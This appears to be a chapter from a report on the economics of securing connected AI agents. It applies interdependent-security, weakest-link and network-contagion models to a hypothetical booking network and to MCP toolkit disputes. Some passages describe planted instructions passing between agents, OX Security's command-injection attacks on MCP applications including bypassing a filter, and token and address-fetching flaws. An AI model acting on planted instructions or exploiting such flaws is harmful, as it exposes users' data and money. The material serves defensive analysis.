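Except for El Al, airlines that screened their own passengers' luggage usually accepted bags from other airlines without checking them again. In December 1988, a bag containing a bomb was checked in at Malta and passed through Frankfurt to London, where it was transferred to Pan Am flight 103. Nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or London, and the bomb exploded over Lockerbie. Screening every bag its own passengers checked in would not have protected Pan Am from this bomb.

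In the model, two identical airlines each decide whether to buy a screening system, without knowing what the other will do. The system costs *c*. Without it, an airline has a probability *p* of a direct breach, meaning that a bomb it accepted explodes on its own plane. It also has a probability *q* of passing a bomb to the other airline, where it explodes. Either way, the airline whose plane is destroyed loses *L*. Screening removes an airline's direct risk completely but has no effect on the bags it receives from its partner. An airline's expected cost is therefore:

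| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline protects** | c | c + qL |
| **Airline does not protect** | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) is there because a plane can be destroyed only once, so a bomb from the partner adds to the loss only if a bomb in the airline's own bags has not already destroyed the plane.

If the partner protects, screening saves the airline pL, so it is worth buying when c is below pL. If the partner does not protect, subtracting qL from the bottom right-hand cell gives a saving of pL − pqL, or p(1 − q)L. This is smaller because, with probability q, a bomb from the partner would destroy the plane even if the airline screened.

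### Booker and Payer

To apply the model to the booking network, suppose Booker's and Payer's developers can each buy one security package, instead of choosing how much to spend as before. A breach costs either developer $4 million, whichever agent the attacker entered through. Let p be 0.1 and q be 0.2. As with the airlines, q can exceed p because a planted instruction can pass through Booker and harm Payer without costing Booker's developer much.

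With these numbers, p(1 − q)L is $320,000 and pL is $400,000. If neither developer protects, each has an expected loss of pL + (1 − p)qL, or $1.12 million.

| Yearly cost of the package | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Under $320,000 | Both protect |
| $320,000 to $400,000 | Either both protect or neither does |
| $400,000 to $1.12m | Neither protects, though both would gain if both did |
| Over $1.12m | Neither protects, and neither would gain if both did |

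Suppose the package costs $360,000. If Payer's developer has bought it, Booker's developer will buy it too, because its expected loss without the package is $400,000. If Payer's developer has not bought it, Booker's developer will not buy it either, because its expected cost would be $1.16 million with the package and $1.12 million without it. Both buying and neither buying are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone. But each developer is $760,000 better off when both buy. It is a coordination failure if they remain unprotected only because each expects the other to.

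If protection costs $600,000, Booker's developer no longer needs to predict what Payer's developer will do, because going without protection is cheaper either way. The same is true for Payer's developer. So neither protects, and each has an expected loss of $1.12 million when they could both have paid $600,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

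These ranges include only the two developers' losses. If travellers also lose money, protection can be worthwhile for the developers and travellers as a group even when it costs more than $1.12 million.

The developers may also face different prices. Booker reads text from strangers all day, so its security package might cost $450,000 while Payer's costs $250,000. Payer's developer would then buy its package and Booker's would not, leaving Payer's developer with an expected cost of $1.05 million, including $800,000 for breaches that arrive through Booker. A little over $50,000 a year would persuade Booker's developer to buy its package too, and Payer's developer could pay far more than that and still gain. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that most of this literature assumes each party acts alone, although firms can and do work together on security.

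### More than two developers

Now suppose that n identical developers all connect to one another, and that each unprotected developer independently passes a breach to any given partner with probability q. A developer with n − 1 unprotected partners escapes contagion with probability (1 − q)^(n−1). Its own protection is useful only in that case, so the lower threshold becomes p(1 − q)^(n−1)L.

| Connected developers | Most a developer would pay if nobody else protects |
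|---|---|
| 2 | $320,000 |
| 3 | $256,000 |
| 5 | $164,000 |
| 10 | $54,000 |
| 20 | $5,800 |

The upper threshold stays at $400,000 because a developer whose partners are all protected faces only its own direct risk. With ten developers, if a package costs between $54,000 and $400,000, either all of them or none of them could therefore end up buying it. The lower threshold approaches zero as the number of developers grows, so on a very large network a package must be almost free for a developer to buy it when no one else has.

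Identical developers end up either all buying protection or all going without it. Suppose all but one had bought it. Each of them would find protection worthwhile despite having one unprotected partner. The last developer has no unprotected partners, so protection would be worth even more to it, and it would buy too.

The threshold does not shrink like this for airlines. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so a given bomb is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them. With the same numbers, the lower threshold would rise slightly, from $320,000 for two airlines towards about $327,000 for very many. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with a computer virus, which can damage every machine on a network without being used up. Most attacks on agents are more like the virus. An attacker who controls Booker can send the same planted instruction to all its partners, and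 the intruder at Drift copied data from many customers in the same few days.

In this calculation, n should count the developer itself and only those others that can pass a breach to it, which may be far fewer than the whole network. Kunreuther and Heal make the same adjustment for apartment fires, which usually spread only to nearby floors. A developer with three partners in a network of a thousand should start with n = 4, then add any indirect routes by which a breach could arrive.

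Developers with many partners may have the least reason to protect themselves. In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz simulated the baggage game with 122 real airlines, using 35,362 flight reservations from one day in August 2002 to estimate how often bags moved between each pair. They set the direct risk at 1%, an arbitrary figure they hoped was unrealistically high, and the cost of screening at 0.9% of the loss. An airline would therefore screen only if the chance of a bomb arriving from its partners was below 10%. The smaller airlines all ended up screening fully, while the 13 busiest stopped screening because they received so many bags from others. The simulation shows what the model implies for a realistic network, not how airlines actually behaved.

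### When losses add up

The two equilibria depend on the assumption that the loss can happen only once. *You Can Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) shows this by comparing nuclear accidents with acid rain.

In the reactor example, two small neighbouring countries each have a 10% chance of a meltdown unless they buy safeguards. One meltdown would ruin both countries, at a cost of 1,000 each, and a second would add nothing to the loss. If neither country buys safeguards, each has an expected loss of 190. A country will pay up to 100 for safeguards if its neighbour has them, but only up to 90 if it doesn't. In the acid rain example, each country's pollution has a 10% chance of costing each country 1,000, but the damage from the two sources adds up. Without any prevention, each country has an expected loss of 200, and each will pay up to 100 to prevent its own pollution whatever its neighbour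 does.

The same change removes the coordination problem between Booker and Payer. If a second breach costs as much as the first, each developer has an expected loss of $1.2 million when neither protects, and protecting saves a developer $400,000 whether or not the other does. Both therefore buy protection if it costs less than $400,000 and neither does if it costs more, so there is no better equilibrium. At prices between $400,000 and $1.2 million, they underinvest only because each ignores the loss it causes the other.

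Many of the losses from connected agents add up. Two separate frauds cost about twice as much as one, and a firm that suffers two data breaches has to investigate twice. But a firm can go bankrupt only once, and it can permanently lose the same customer only once. A developer will often face both kinds of loss. If a second breach cost half as much as the first, the lower threshold would be $360,000, which would halve the range of prices with two equilibria.

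That range is also narrow when breaches are rare. If p and q were both 1% instead of 10% and 20%, the two developers would have two equilibria only at prices between $39,600 and $40,000. The prisoner's dilemma would cover prices from $40,000 to $79,600, a range about a hundred times as wide. But with 100 connected developers, the lower end of the two-equilibrium range would fall to about $14,800, because at least one of a developer's 99 partners would probably pass on a breach. Coordination failure is therefore most plausible when contagion is likely, a developer has many partners and a first breach does most of the possible damage.

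### Protection that also covers the link

Kunreuther and Heal assume that protection doesn't stop threats from partners. In their computer example, a machine's owner can block attacks from outside but not a virus arriving over the internal network, which is assumed to be safe. Developers of connected agents can often protect against partners too. For example, Payer's developer could cap payments or check each request, which would stop some attacks that arrive through Booker.

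Suppose Payer's package also stops a share *b* of the attacks that come from Booker. If Booker is unprotected, the package is then worth p(1 − q)L + bqL to Payer's developer, or $320,000 plus b × $800,000. When b is 10%, that comes to $400,000, the same as when Booker is protected. When b is higher, Payer's developer is more willing to protect itself if Booker is unprotected, which reverses the original result.

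Kunreuther and Heal note that a person has the most reason to get vaccinated when few others have, and little reason when everyone else has. Similarly, if both developers could buy a package that stopped every attack from either direction, at prices between $400,000 and $1.12 million one would buy it and the other would rely on the buyer. Lelarge also found cases in which each new investor makes the whole network safer while the incentive to invest falls. In *BRAID*, Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues (2026) study games in which a firm can do less when its neighbours do more.

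An assessor therefore has to find out which attacks a security measure covers before deciding how partners' choices affect the case for buying it. Screening hotel listings protects Booker only against attacks from outside, while a payment cap at Payer limits the damage whether a bad request comes from Booker or from someone who has broken into Payer directly.

### What bringing firms together can fix

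An industry meeting can solve a coordination failure. When the package costs $360,000, Booker's developer wants to buy it as long as it believes Payer's developer will too. Once both have promised to buy it, neither has a reason to break the promise. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could have solved the same problem for airlines by persuading its members that they would all be better off if everyone screened bags.

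If the package cost $600,000, the same meeting would probably fail. Both developers could agree that joint protection was better, but either could then save $200,000 a year by breaking the agreement. To change the outcome, someone would have to alter what the developers pay, for instance with a penalty, a subsidy or a contract that makes one compensate the other. When losses simply add up, every case of underinvestment is like this.

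The two problems require fines of very different sizes. For each developer to protect itself whether or not the other does, the fine for being unprotected must exceed the gap between the package's price and p(1 − q)L. The minimum fine is just over $40,000 when the package costs $360,000 and just over $280,000 when it costs $600,000, though neither developer pays it if both protect themselves.

To tell the problems apart, an assessor can ask whether the developer would buy the protection if all its partners already had it. A developer that would, but hasn't, may be waiting for the others. A developer can always blame its partners, so the assessor should check the answer by comparing the price of the protection with pL, the developer's expected loss from direct breaches alone. If the price is higher, assurances about partners won't be enough to make the protection worth buying.

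Heal and Kunreuther show that when firms differ, persuading one or a few of the most influential to invest in security can sometimes lead all the others to follow. They call this tipping.

### Laboratory experiments

In the model, developers compare expected costs correctly. But when researchers tested versions of the game on people, mostly students playing for small sums, the players often didn't behave as the model predicts.

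In *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007) studied the case in which going without protection is always cheaper for the individual. They paired 520 people anonymously for ten-round games in which protection cost 12 units of play money. In one version, a player who went without protection was certain to cause both players a loss. In the others, going without protection gave both players a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of a larger loss, set so that expected costs stayed about the same.

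Players protected themselves in 57% of decisions when the loss was certain. When the loss was random, the rate was 31% if players learned their partner's choice and 35% if they saw only their own results. The rate was lowest, at 26%, when the loss was largest and least likely. This is discouraging for security, because a developer can neglect precautions for years before anything goes wrong. Still, all these rates are well above the zero that theory predicts for selfish players who know when the game will end.

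When players could see each other's choices, they protected in the next round 88% of the time if both had just protected, and 8% of the time if neither had. Part of that difference arises because some people are more inclined to protect. After allowing for this, Kunreuther and colleagues estimated that seeing a partner protect multiplied a typical player's odds of protecting next time by about 2.4. When players had to work out their partner's choice from their own losses, that choice had no clear effect on whether they protected next. Developers who cannot see inside each other's agents are in a similar position, so evidence of a partner's precautions might help even where a promise alone would not.

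Other experiments used games with two equilibria. Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, had 95 students play in groups of seven or five. In each round, players received 30 cents and risked losing 24 cents. In the basic game, played in groups of seven, protection cost 4 cents and paid off on average only if at least five of the other six players also bought it. The theory predicts that either everyone will protect or no one will. In the first 15 rounds, only about 3% of outcomes across all the groups fitted either prediction. In a simpler game with the same average payoffs, where both choices were free, 10% did.

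Players reacted to luck instead of calculating what the others' choices implied. Among those who had gone without protection, players who lost money were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it in the next round than players who didn't. Players were no more likely to buy it after a round in which it would have been the better choice. The games lasted half an hour and were played for cents, so a company with a security team might well reason more carefully. But a developer that raises its security budget only after a breach would be behaving much like these students.

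Shafran also tested two subsidies. The first halved the price of protection for everyone, which made it worth buying when as few as three others bought it. The share of players who bought protection rose by about 26 percentage points. The second paid the full cost for two members of each group of seven, in the hope that the rest would follow. The experiment treated those two as already protected and let the other five play. Their rate of protection rose by only 6 to 9 points, which may have been chance. When the two fully funded members are counted, the two subsidies produced about the same amount of protection per dollar.

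Letting people see one another's decisions helped more reliably. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, found that coordination failures were pervasive when players chose simultaneously and less common when they could choose in turn. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an earlier version of this experiment, in which players in groups of four saw each decision as soon as someone made it. A developer could similarly show its partners an audit before they set their own budgets.

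Hess and colleagues also found that players coordinated more when each player's own investment could prevent the largest single threat to that player. This fits the model, in which protection is worth more when p is large and q is small. In the booking network, the main danger to Booker's developer is the text Booker reads from strangers, while the main danger to Payer's developer may be the requests that Booker sends. The finding suggests that Booker's developer would need less reassurance about its partners than Payer's developer would.

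## When security depends on the least, the total or the best effort

In the games between Booker and Payer, each developer either bought a security package or went without. But most security work comes in degrees, and the result depends on how the developers' efforts combine. If ten developers each do a modest amount, the group may be fairly safe, or the one who does slightly less than the rest may expose them all.

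In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways that individual efforts can combine. In the weakest-link case, everyone's safety depends on the smallest effort. For example, if each landowner on a low, round island builds the sea wall along their own coast, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. In the best-shot case, only the largest effort counts, as when several batteries defend a city against a single missile and one hit is enough. In the total-effort case, the sum of everyone's efforts counts, as when many builders strengthen one city wall.

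### Varian's model

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the distinction to computer systems. Each developer *i* chooses an effort x_i, at a cost of c_i per unit. The network stays secure with probability P(F), where F is the smallest, the summed or the largest effort, depending on the case. Developer *i* gains v_i if the network stays secure, so its expected payoff is:

P(F) × v_i − c_i × x_i

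As in the Gordon-Loeb model, each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before, and a developer working alone would stop adding effort where P′(x) × v_i = c_i. This preferred level of effort depends only on the developer's benefit-cost ratio, v_i/c_i.

For the booking network, let P be 1 − e^(−F). In units of $100,000, each unit of effort costs a developer 1, and a secure year is worth 10 to Payer's developer, 4 to Booker's and 2 to Assistant's. A developer working alone would choose an effort of ln(v), where v is what a secure year is worth to it, so the three would choose 2.30, 1.39 and 0.69.

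In the weakest-link case, any effort above the lowest in the group is wasted, so each developer matches its least careful partner, up to its own preferred level. Any common effort from 0 to 0.69 is stable, because no developer gains by changing its own effort alone. Assistant's developer will not go above 0.69, so the network has at most a 50% chance of staying secure. For the three together, a secure year is worth 16 and raising everyone's effort by one unit costs 3. The social optimum is the effort x at which 16 × e^(−x) = 3. This is 1.67 for each developer and gives an 81% chance of staying secure.

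When security depends on total effort, Payer's developer supplies all of it. It adds effort until the sum reaches 2.30, and at that level the other developers have no reason to add any. The optimal sum is 2.77.

| | What the developers choose | Chance of staying secure | Best for all three | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | At most 0.69 each | At most 50% | 1.67 each | 81% |
| Total effort | 2.30 by Payer's developer alone | 90% | 2.77 in total | 94% |
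| Best shot | 2.30 by Payer's developer or 1.39 by Booker's | 90% or 75% | 2.77 by one developer | 94% |

The three developers together lose only about $13,000 a year to free riding in the total-effort case, although it looks unfair. In the weakest-link case they lose at least $206,000, even though they all contribute equally. An assessor who looked only for free riders would therefore miss the network with the larger loss.

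Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the developer who has the highest ratio doing everything. This example has a second stable outcome. If Booker's developer is already making an effort of 1.39, Payer's developer can't add to it and would have to start from zero. That would leave Payer's developer with $670,000, compared with $750,000 from relying on Booker's 75%, so it leaves the work to Booker's developer, which values the result less.

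In the weakest-link case, Payer's developer could pay the others to do more. If all three moved from 0.69 to 1.67, Assistant's developer would be about $36,000 worse off and Payer's about $214,000 better off, so Payer's developer could cover that loss and still gain. But it would need a way to check Assistant's effort, and the deal would also have to bind Booker's developer, which would otherwise stop at 1.39.

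### How the number of developers and the order of choices matter

Varian shows that if all developers in a weakest-link network are identical, the best stable outcome is also the social optimum, regardless of the number of developers, because each one adds the same benefit and the same cost as the others. Underinvestment in a weakest-link network therefore comes from differences between developers, from a failure to reach the best stable outcome, or from losses that fall on outsiders such as travellers.

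Identical developers do worse under total effort. If a secure year is worth 4 to each of them, their combined effort is 1.39 whether there are three of them or 100. The socially optimal effort rises from 2.48 with three developers to 5.99 with 100, because the same work protects more developers.

When developers have different security costs, a total-effort network tends to become safer as it grows, because it is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. Growth makes a weakest-link network less safe, since it raises the chance that at least one developer finds security expensive.

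The order in which developers commit also matters. In a weakest-link network, committing in turn leads to the best stable outcome, because the first developer knows that the others will match its effort. Under total effort, a developer that goes first can leave the work to someone else. Suppose only Payer's and Booker's developers are involved, and Payer's developer convincingly announces that it will do nothing. Booker's developer will then make an effort of 1.39, and the chance of staying secure will fall from 90% to 75%. Varian advises letting the developer with the lower benefit-cost ratio commit first. Publishing security plans is therefore a good way to reassure partners in a chain, but it may reduce contributions to shared maintenance.

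### Experiments with the weakest-link case

Varian considers it natural to expect the best of the stable outcomes, since everyone prefers it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Players chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

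In seven groups of 14 to 16 people, 31% of players chose 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, the lowest choice in every group was 1, and 72% of players chose it. Players who kept the same partner did far better, with 12 of 14 pairs settling on 7. The rewards were the same for groups and pairs, but a player in a pair had to trust only one other person.

The experimenters also made effort free for several rounds. Almost everyone in the large groups then chose 7, but the groups soon fell back to low effort once the cost returned. The effect of a temporary security subsidy might fade in the same way if developers still doubt one another when the subsidy ends.

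Roberto Weber had more lasting success by growing groups gradually. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), he started with pairs and slowly added players up to a total of 12, showing newcomers what the group had done so far. Some of these groups kept their effort high, while groups that began at full size did not. Unlike the players, developers have contracts and can talk to each other, so real networks may do better than the large groups did. Still, coordination is much easier among three developers who know each other than in a marketplace where hundreds of agents connect automatically.

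### Preventing a breach or reducing one's own loss

A developer can also spend money on making a breach less harmful to itself. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, add this choice to the three cases. Each player picks a level of protection, *e*, and a level of self-insurance, *s*, both between 0 and 1. Self-insurance here means reducing the size of one's own loss, for instance by keeping backups, and has nothing to do with buying a policy. A player's expected cost is:

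pL × (1 − s) × (1 − H) + b × e + c × s

Here pL is the expected loss without precautions, b and c are the prices of full protection and full self-insurance, and H, the group's joint protection, is the lowest, average or highest *e*.

Suppose pL is $400,000, as it was for Booker and Payer, full protection costs $200,000 and full self-insurance costs $250,000. In the weakest-link case, everyone would be best off with full protection. But if the least careful partner chooses a protection level *e*, a developer that matches it faces a total cost of $400,000 − $200,000 × *e*. When *e* is below 0.75, self-insurance is cheaper, so the developer gives up on protection altogether, even if the partner's level is as high as 0.7.

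Large groups are fragile when their security depends on whichever member makes the least effort. If each of 100 developers has an independent 1% chance of doing nothing, there is a 63% chance that at least one does nothing. Grossklags and colleagues write that "the slightest rumor" of one defection is enough to make the whole group switch to self-insurance.

When security depends on total effort, a developer receives only a share of the benefit from its own protection. With three developers, one that protects fully spends $200,000 to reduce its own expected loss by $133,000. Each therefore self-insures for $250,000, although each would pay only $200,000 if all three protected fully.

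In the best-shot case, Grossklags and colleagues find no equilibrium with protection. If nobody protects, every player wants to, but once one does, the others want to stop. This is compatible with Varian's result, in which one developer does all the work, because having one protector and everyone else relying on it would also be stable in Grossklags and colleagues' game once the players had reached it. But identical players who choose at the same time have no way of settling who the protector will be.

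They also introduce a weakest-target game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected player. Each player then tries to be slightly safer than the weakest one, and in almost all the settings they examine, the players spend more on protection than is best for the group. The players would do better with a cheap decoy machine that attracts the attacker.

Self-insurance can hide underinvestment in the security of connected agents. A developer that puts $250,000 into backups and a recovery team spends more than one that puts $200,000 into protection, but backups don't retrieve passport numbers that a thief has already copied. Narrow permissions, by contrast, limit the harm to travellers and partners as well as to the developer. An assessor should ask whose losses a measure reduces before counting it as security spending.

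### Delegated permissions and layered defences

An assessor can decide which case a real link resembles by imagining that only one developer improves security. The link is close to the weakest-link case if the improvement helps only when that developer is the least careful of the group. It is a total-effort case if the improvement helps about equally whoever makes it, and a best-shot case if one developer's work can make everyone else's unnecessary.

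A chain of delegated permissions, such as the one from Assistant through Booker to Payer, is close to the weakest-link case. If every agent accepts what it receives without further checks, an attacker needs to control only one of them. If each of the three developers has an 80% chance of keeping attackers out for a year, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%.

Shared access tokens can create such a chain without anyone planning it. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article on a German AI site, describes a flaw in one of the official toolkits for building MCP servers. The toolkit did not check whether a token had been issued for the server that received it. Where a company used one system to issue tokens for many services, a token for any of them would also open the MCP server, so the server was only as secure as the least secure of those services.

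In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman disputes the idea that a system is only as secure as its weakest part. Hoepman argues that engineers don't build secure systems as chains, just as they don't build planes that crash when one engine fails. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock still has to get past the alarm. Someone who forges money on a smart card may succeed briefly, until the payment system detects the odd transactions and blocks the card.

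If three checks each independently stop 80% of attacks and an attacker must pass all of them, together they stop 99.2%. In the booking network, these checks could be Booker screening listings, Payer capping payments and the traveller confirming unusual charges.

But the 99.2% figure holds only if the checks fail independently. If Booker and Payer both use the same language model to look for planted instructions, wording that gets past one check may well get past the other. In the worst case, the second check adds nothing. A fixed cap on payments is a better second layer because no text that an agent reads can raise it.

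Each layer also protects against only some types of loss. A payment cap limits how much money can be stolen, but it doesn't protect passport details once Booker has them. The same network can therefore be layered for one type of loss and a chain for another, so the assessor has to classify each type separately. Hoepman is right about well-designed systems, but the survey finding that most firms give agents more access than they need suggests that many connected agents are not well designed. Free riding also returns when different developers run the layers, since Booker's developer may screen less carefully if it knows that Payer will catch the worst mistakes.

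### Shared code and the Heartbleed flaw

Anderson and Moore observed that a single program can involve all three cases. Writing code resembles the weakest-link case, because the most careless programmer may introduce a flaw. Testing depends more on everyone's total effort, and a sound overall design may come from one outstanding person.

OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic, shows what can happen when upkeep depends on total effort. In April 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in the released code for two years, and the internet monitoring firm Netcraft estimated that it affected about half a million trusted websites.

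Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's finances, described them in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014). The project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Support contracts and consulting brought in more, but always less than $1 million a year. Only one developer worked on the code full time. In the days after the disclosure, donations totaled about $9,000, mostly in small sums from individuals.

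Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and others each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit.

Free riding explains only part of the earlier neglect. In Varian's model, the user with the most at stake keeps paying until another dollar is no longer worth it. For several of these companies, their own risk alone would easily have justified the salary of one more reviewer. Many had probably never asked who maintained the code, or had assumed that somebody else was checking it. After April 2014, the companies knew the risk, and the foundation gave competitors a way to share the cost.

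It is less certain that the money would have prevented Heartbleed. One of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed the faulty code before accepting it and missed the mistake. More reviewers would have been more likely to catch it, but nobody can say by how much. OpenSSL is still one of the stronger examples of underinvestment in shared software, because another reviewer would have cost so little compared with the clean-up.

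Unlike the upkeep, the clean-up required work from every website owner, who had to install the project's corrected version and replace any keys that might have leaked. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found that only about 10% of the sites known to be vulnerable had replaced their web certificates within a month.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol toolkits

A flaw in a toolkit is closest to the best-shot case when its maintainers can fix it once for everyone. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, called for such a fix to the official MCP toolkits. These toolkits can start an MCP server on the user's own computer by running a command that the application supplies. OX found applications that let outsiders influence this command, which could give an attacker control of the computer.

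OX Security, which sells products that detect the problem, counted more than 7,000 servers reachable from the internet and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. The larger figure is an estimate of possible exposure, not a count of successful attacks. More convincingly, OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms. It also sent more than 30 private reports to affected projects. It listed ten vulnerabilities in products built with the toolkits and marked three as patched.

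OX wanted a central fix. It argued that one change to the toolkits would protect every project built on them, but that if thousands of developers each had to do the work, some were guaranteed to get it wrong. According to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, OX's proposals included isolating the commands from the rest of the machine and making developers switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode" before using riskier settings. OX also suggested restricting the toolkits to approved commands.

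Anthropic declined, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post highly critical of the company, quotes its reply that "this design does represent a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour expected and said developers were responsible for checking the input. LangChain and FastMCP, which make software for building agents, gave similar answers. Google's team for its Gemini command-line tool acknowledged a known issue but planned no fix in the near term.

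Anthropic has good reasons for its position. The function exists to start programs, so running a command is not in itself a malfunction. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, once someone chooses to run a malicious server, it already controls whatever that user's account can control. A list of approved commands would not show whether the program started by one of them was malicious. Hirschberg (2026), the technology chief of a security firm, notes in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* that ordinary programming tools have long run commands from a project's configuration files when someone opens the project.

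The project had also already given part of the job to the applications. A rule proposed in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, July 2025) requires applications with one-click installation to show the user the exact command and obtain consent before running it. Developers can evidently do the work, since SecurityWeek reports that OX's otherwise successful attacks failed against GitHub's own installation.

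Many developers did not filter their input. In one coding tool, OX could run a command without the user clicking anything. Another product, Flowise, did filter its input, but OX got past the filter. This result supports OX's claim that the burden is too heavy for individual developers. It also means that a central filter of the same type might fail, so the case for isolation or a strict list of permitted programs is stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* quotes Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor at Ulster University, who sided with OX and called the gap "shocking".

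Calling the behaviour expected means that the toolkit works as designed, but it doesn't establish who can prevent the losses most cheaply. The maintainers could probably do so for less than thousands of developers could, but they bear few of the losses. Suppose a maintainer joins the booking network, gains 2 from a secure year and can produce a unit of security for 0.25. In the best-shot case, one stable outcome is still that Payer's developer does all the work, at a cost of $230,000, with a 90% chance of success. At the social optimum, the maintainer does it for about $107,000, with a chance of nearly 99%. This comparison leaves out the legitimate applications that stricter central defaults would break, and nobody has published an estimate of how many there would be. It also doesn't determine who should be liable if such a flaw causes losses.

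Anthropic did change its security guidance after OX's first report, to recommend using this type of connection "with caution". It had already handed over the protocol, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that the company still maintained the toolkits in question. The Model Context Protocol project's announcement of the July 2026 specification lists stricter rules for credentials but no new limit on local start-up commands. The project's policy still states that the local connection "is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not isolate the program it starts. The project's security group refers questions about such isolation to the group responsible for connections.

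The July revision removed some weaknesses for everyone but gave developers more to do. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis in which the internet company Akamai reached this conclusion before the release. Kale (2026) agrees in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. Because the protocol no longer maintains a session between the two sides, developers have to check every request separately.

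In October, the maintainers published fixes for five flaws in the toolkit for the TypeScript programming language, including the one involving tokens. This central repair is enough for two of the flaws once developers install the update, KIberblick explains, but the other three also require developers to change their own code or settings. For example, the new token check is off unless a developer turns it on.

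The most serious of the five flaws could deliver one user's results to another. It affected servers that handled several users through a single shared connection, as the project's own example code had done. After the maintainers' update, such a server refuses by default to share the connection and stops working properly until its developer rewrites that part. The maintainers were therefore willing to break existing applications when they accepted that the toolkit was at fault.

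Some flaws recur across systems that have no shared code to repair. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had each built MCP servers that could be directed to fetch data from addresses they should not reach, including internal systems. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported the problem to all five, and each fixed its own server. A patch to the official toolkits would not have fixed these servers, because each organisation had written or adapted the faulty code itself. Common guidance or a tested component for fetching addresses might have prevented the mistake, but each developer would still have had to use it.

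## Allowing for network position and for attackers who choose their targets

An agent that hundreds of other developers rely on can spread a breach much further than one that only sends requests to a single partner. The calculations for identical developers left out this difference. They also treated attacks as random, although an attacker can target the developer whose failure would do the most damage or the one with the weakest defences. Uneven networks usually make underinvestment worse, but attackers who choose their targets can turn it into overinvestment.

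### How far a breach can travel

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that a firm's underinvestment is proportional to the contagion it can pass to others. In their model, each firm chooses a level of prevention, c, the share of its own direct risk that it removes. Without prevention, breaches start at each firm at a yearly rate λ, and every breach that reaches a firm costs it w. Prevention costs κc²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. A breach passes along one link with strength t, along two links in a row with strength t², and so on, where strength works roughly like a probability.

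Let R_ij be the combined strength of every route from firm i to firm j. R_ii is firm i's own breach, which counts as 1, plus any contagion that travels out through its partners and comes back. In matrix form, R = (I − tA)⁻¹, where A records which firms can infect each other directly. The two levels of prevention are then:

Chosen by firm i: (wλ/κ) × R_ii

Best for all firms together: (wλ/κ) × (R_i1 + R_i2 + … + R_in)

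The firm protects itself against its own breaches and against contagion that returns to it. A planner would also count the contagion the firm passes on to others. The planner's level of security therefore exceeds the firm's by wλ/κ times the firm's reach, which is the sum of R_ij over all the other firms.

Take wλ/κ as one unit of prevention, and suppose a hub can infect four partners with strength t = 0.2. If the partners can infect no one, the hub chooses 1 unit, but the right amount is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8 units. Each partner also chooses 1 unit, which is correct. If the partners can infect the hub as well, everyone underinvests, though the hub still does so most:

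| | Units chosen | Best for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hub, one-way links | 1 | 1.8 |
| Partner, one-way links | 1 | 1 |
| Hub, two-way links | 1.19 | 2.14 |
| Partner, two-way links | 1.05 | 1.43 |

Suppose a breach costs each firm $4 million, the yearly rate is 10% and κ is $1.6 million. One unit of prevention then removes a quarter of a firm's direct risk for $50,000 a year, and 1.8 units remove 45% for $162,000. With one-way links, moving from 1 unit to 1.8 would cost the hub $112,000 and save it only $80,000, a net loss of $32,000. The move would also save the partners $64,000 between them, so the group as a whole would gain $32,000.

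Counting only direct partners can badly understate reach. Suppose Booker can directly infect only Payer, but Payer sends receipts to the expense agents of ten employers. Booker's reach is 0.2 for Payer plus 10 × 0.04 for the employers, or 0.6 in total, with two-thirds of it coming from the employers. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar pattern in a simulated network of 200 firms with about six direct links each. Average reach was 2.47, with only 0.72 from direct links. In the simulation, requiring every firm to adopt the best level of prevention cut expected harm by 39%, but that figure depends on invented parameters.

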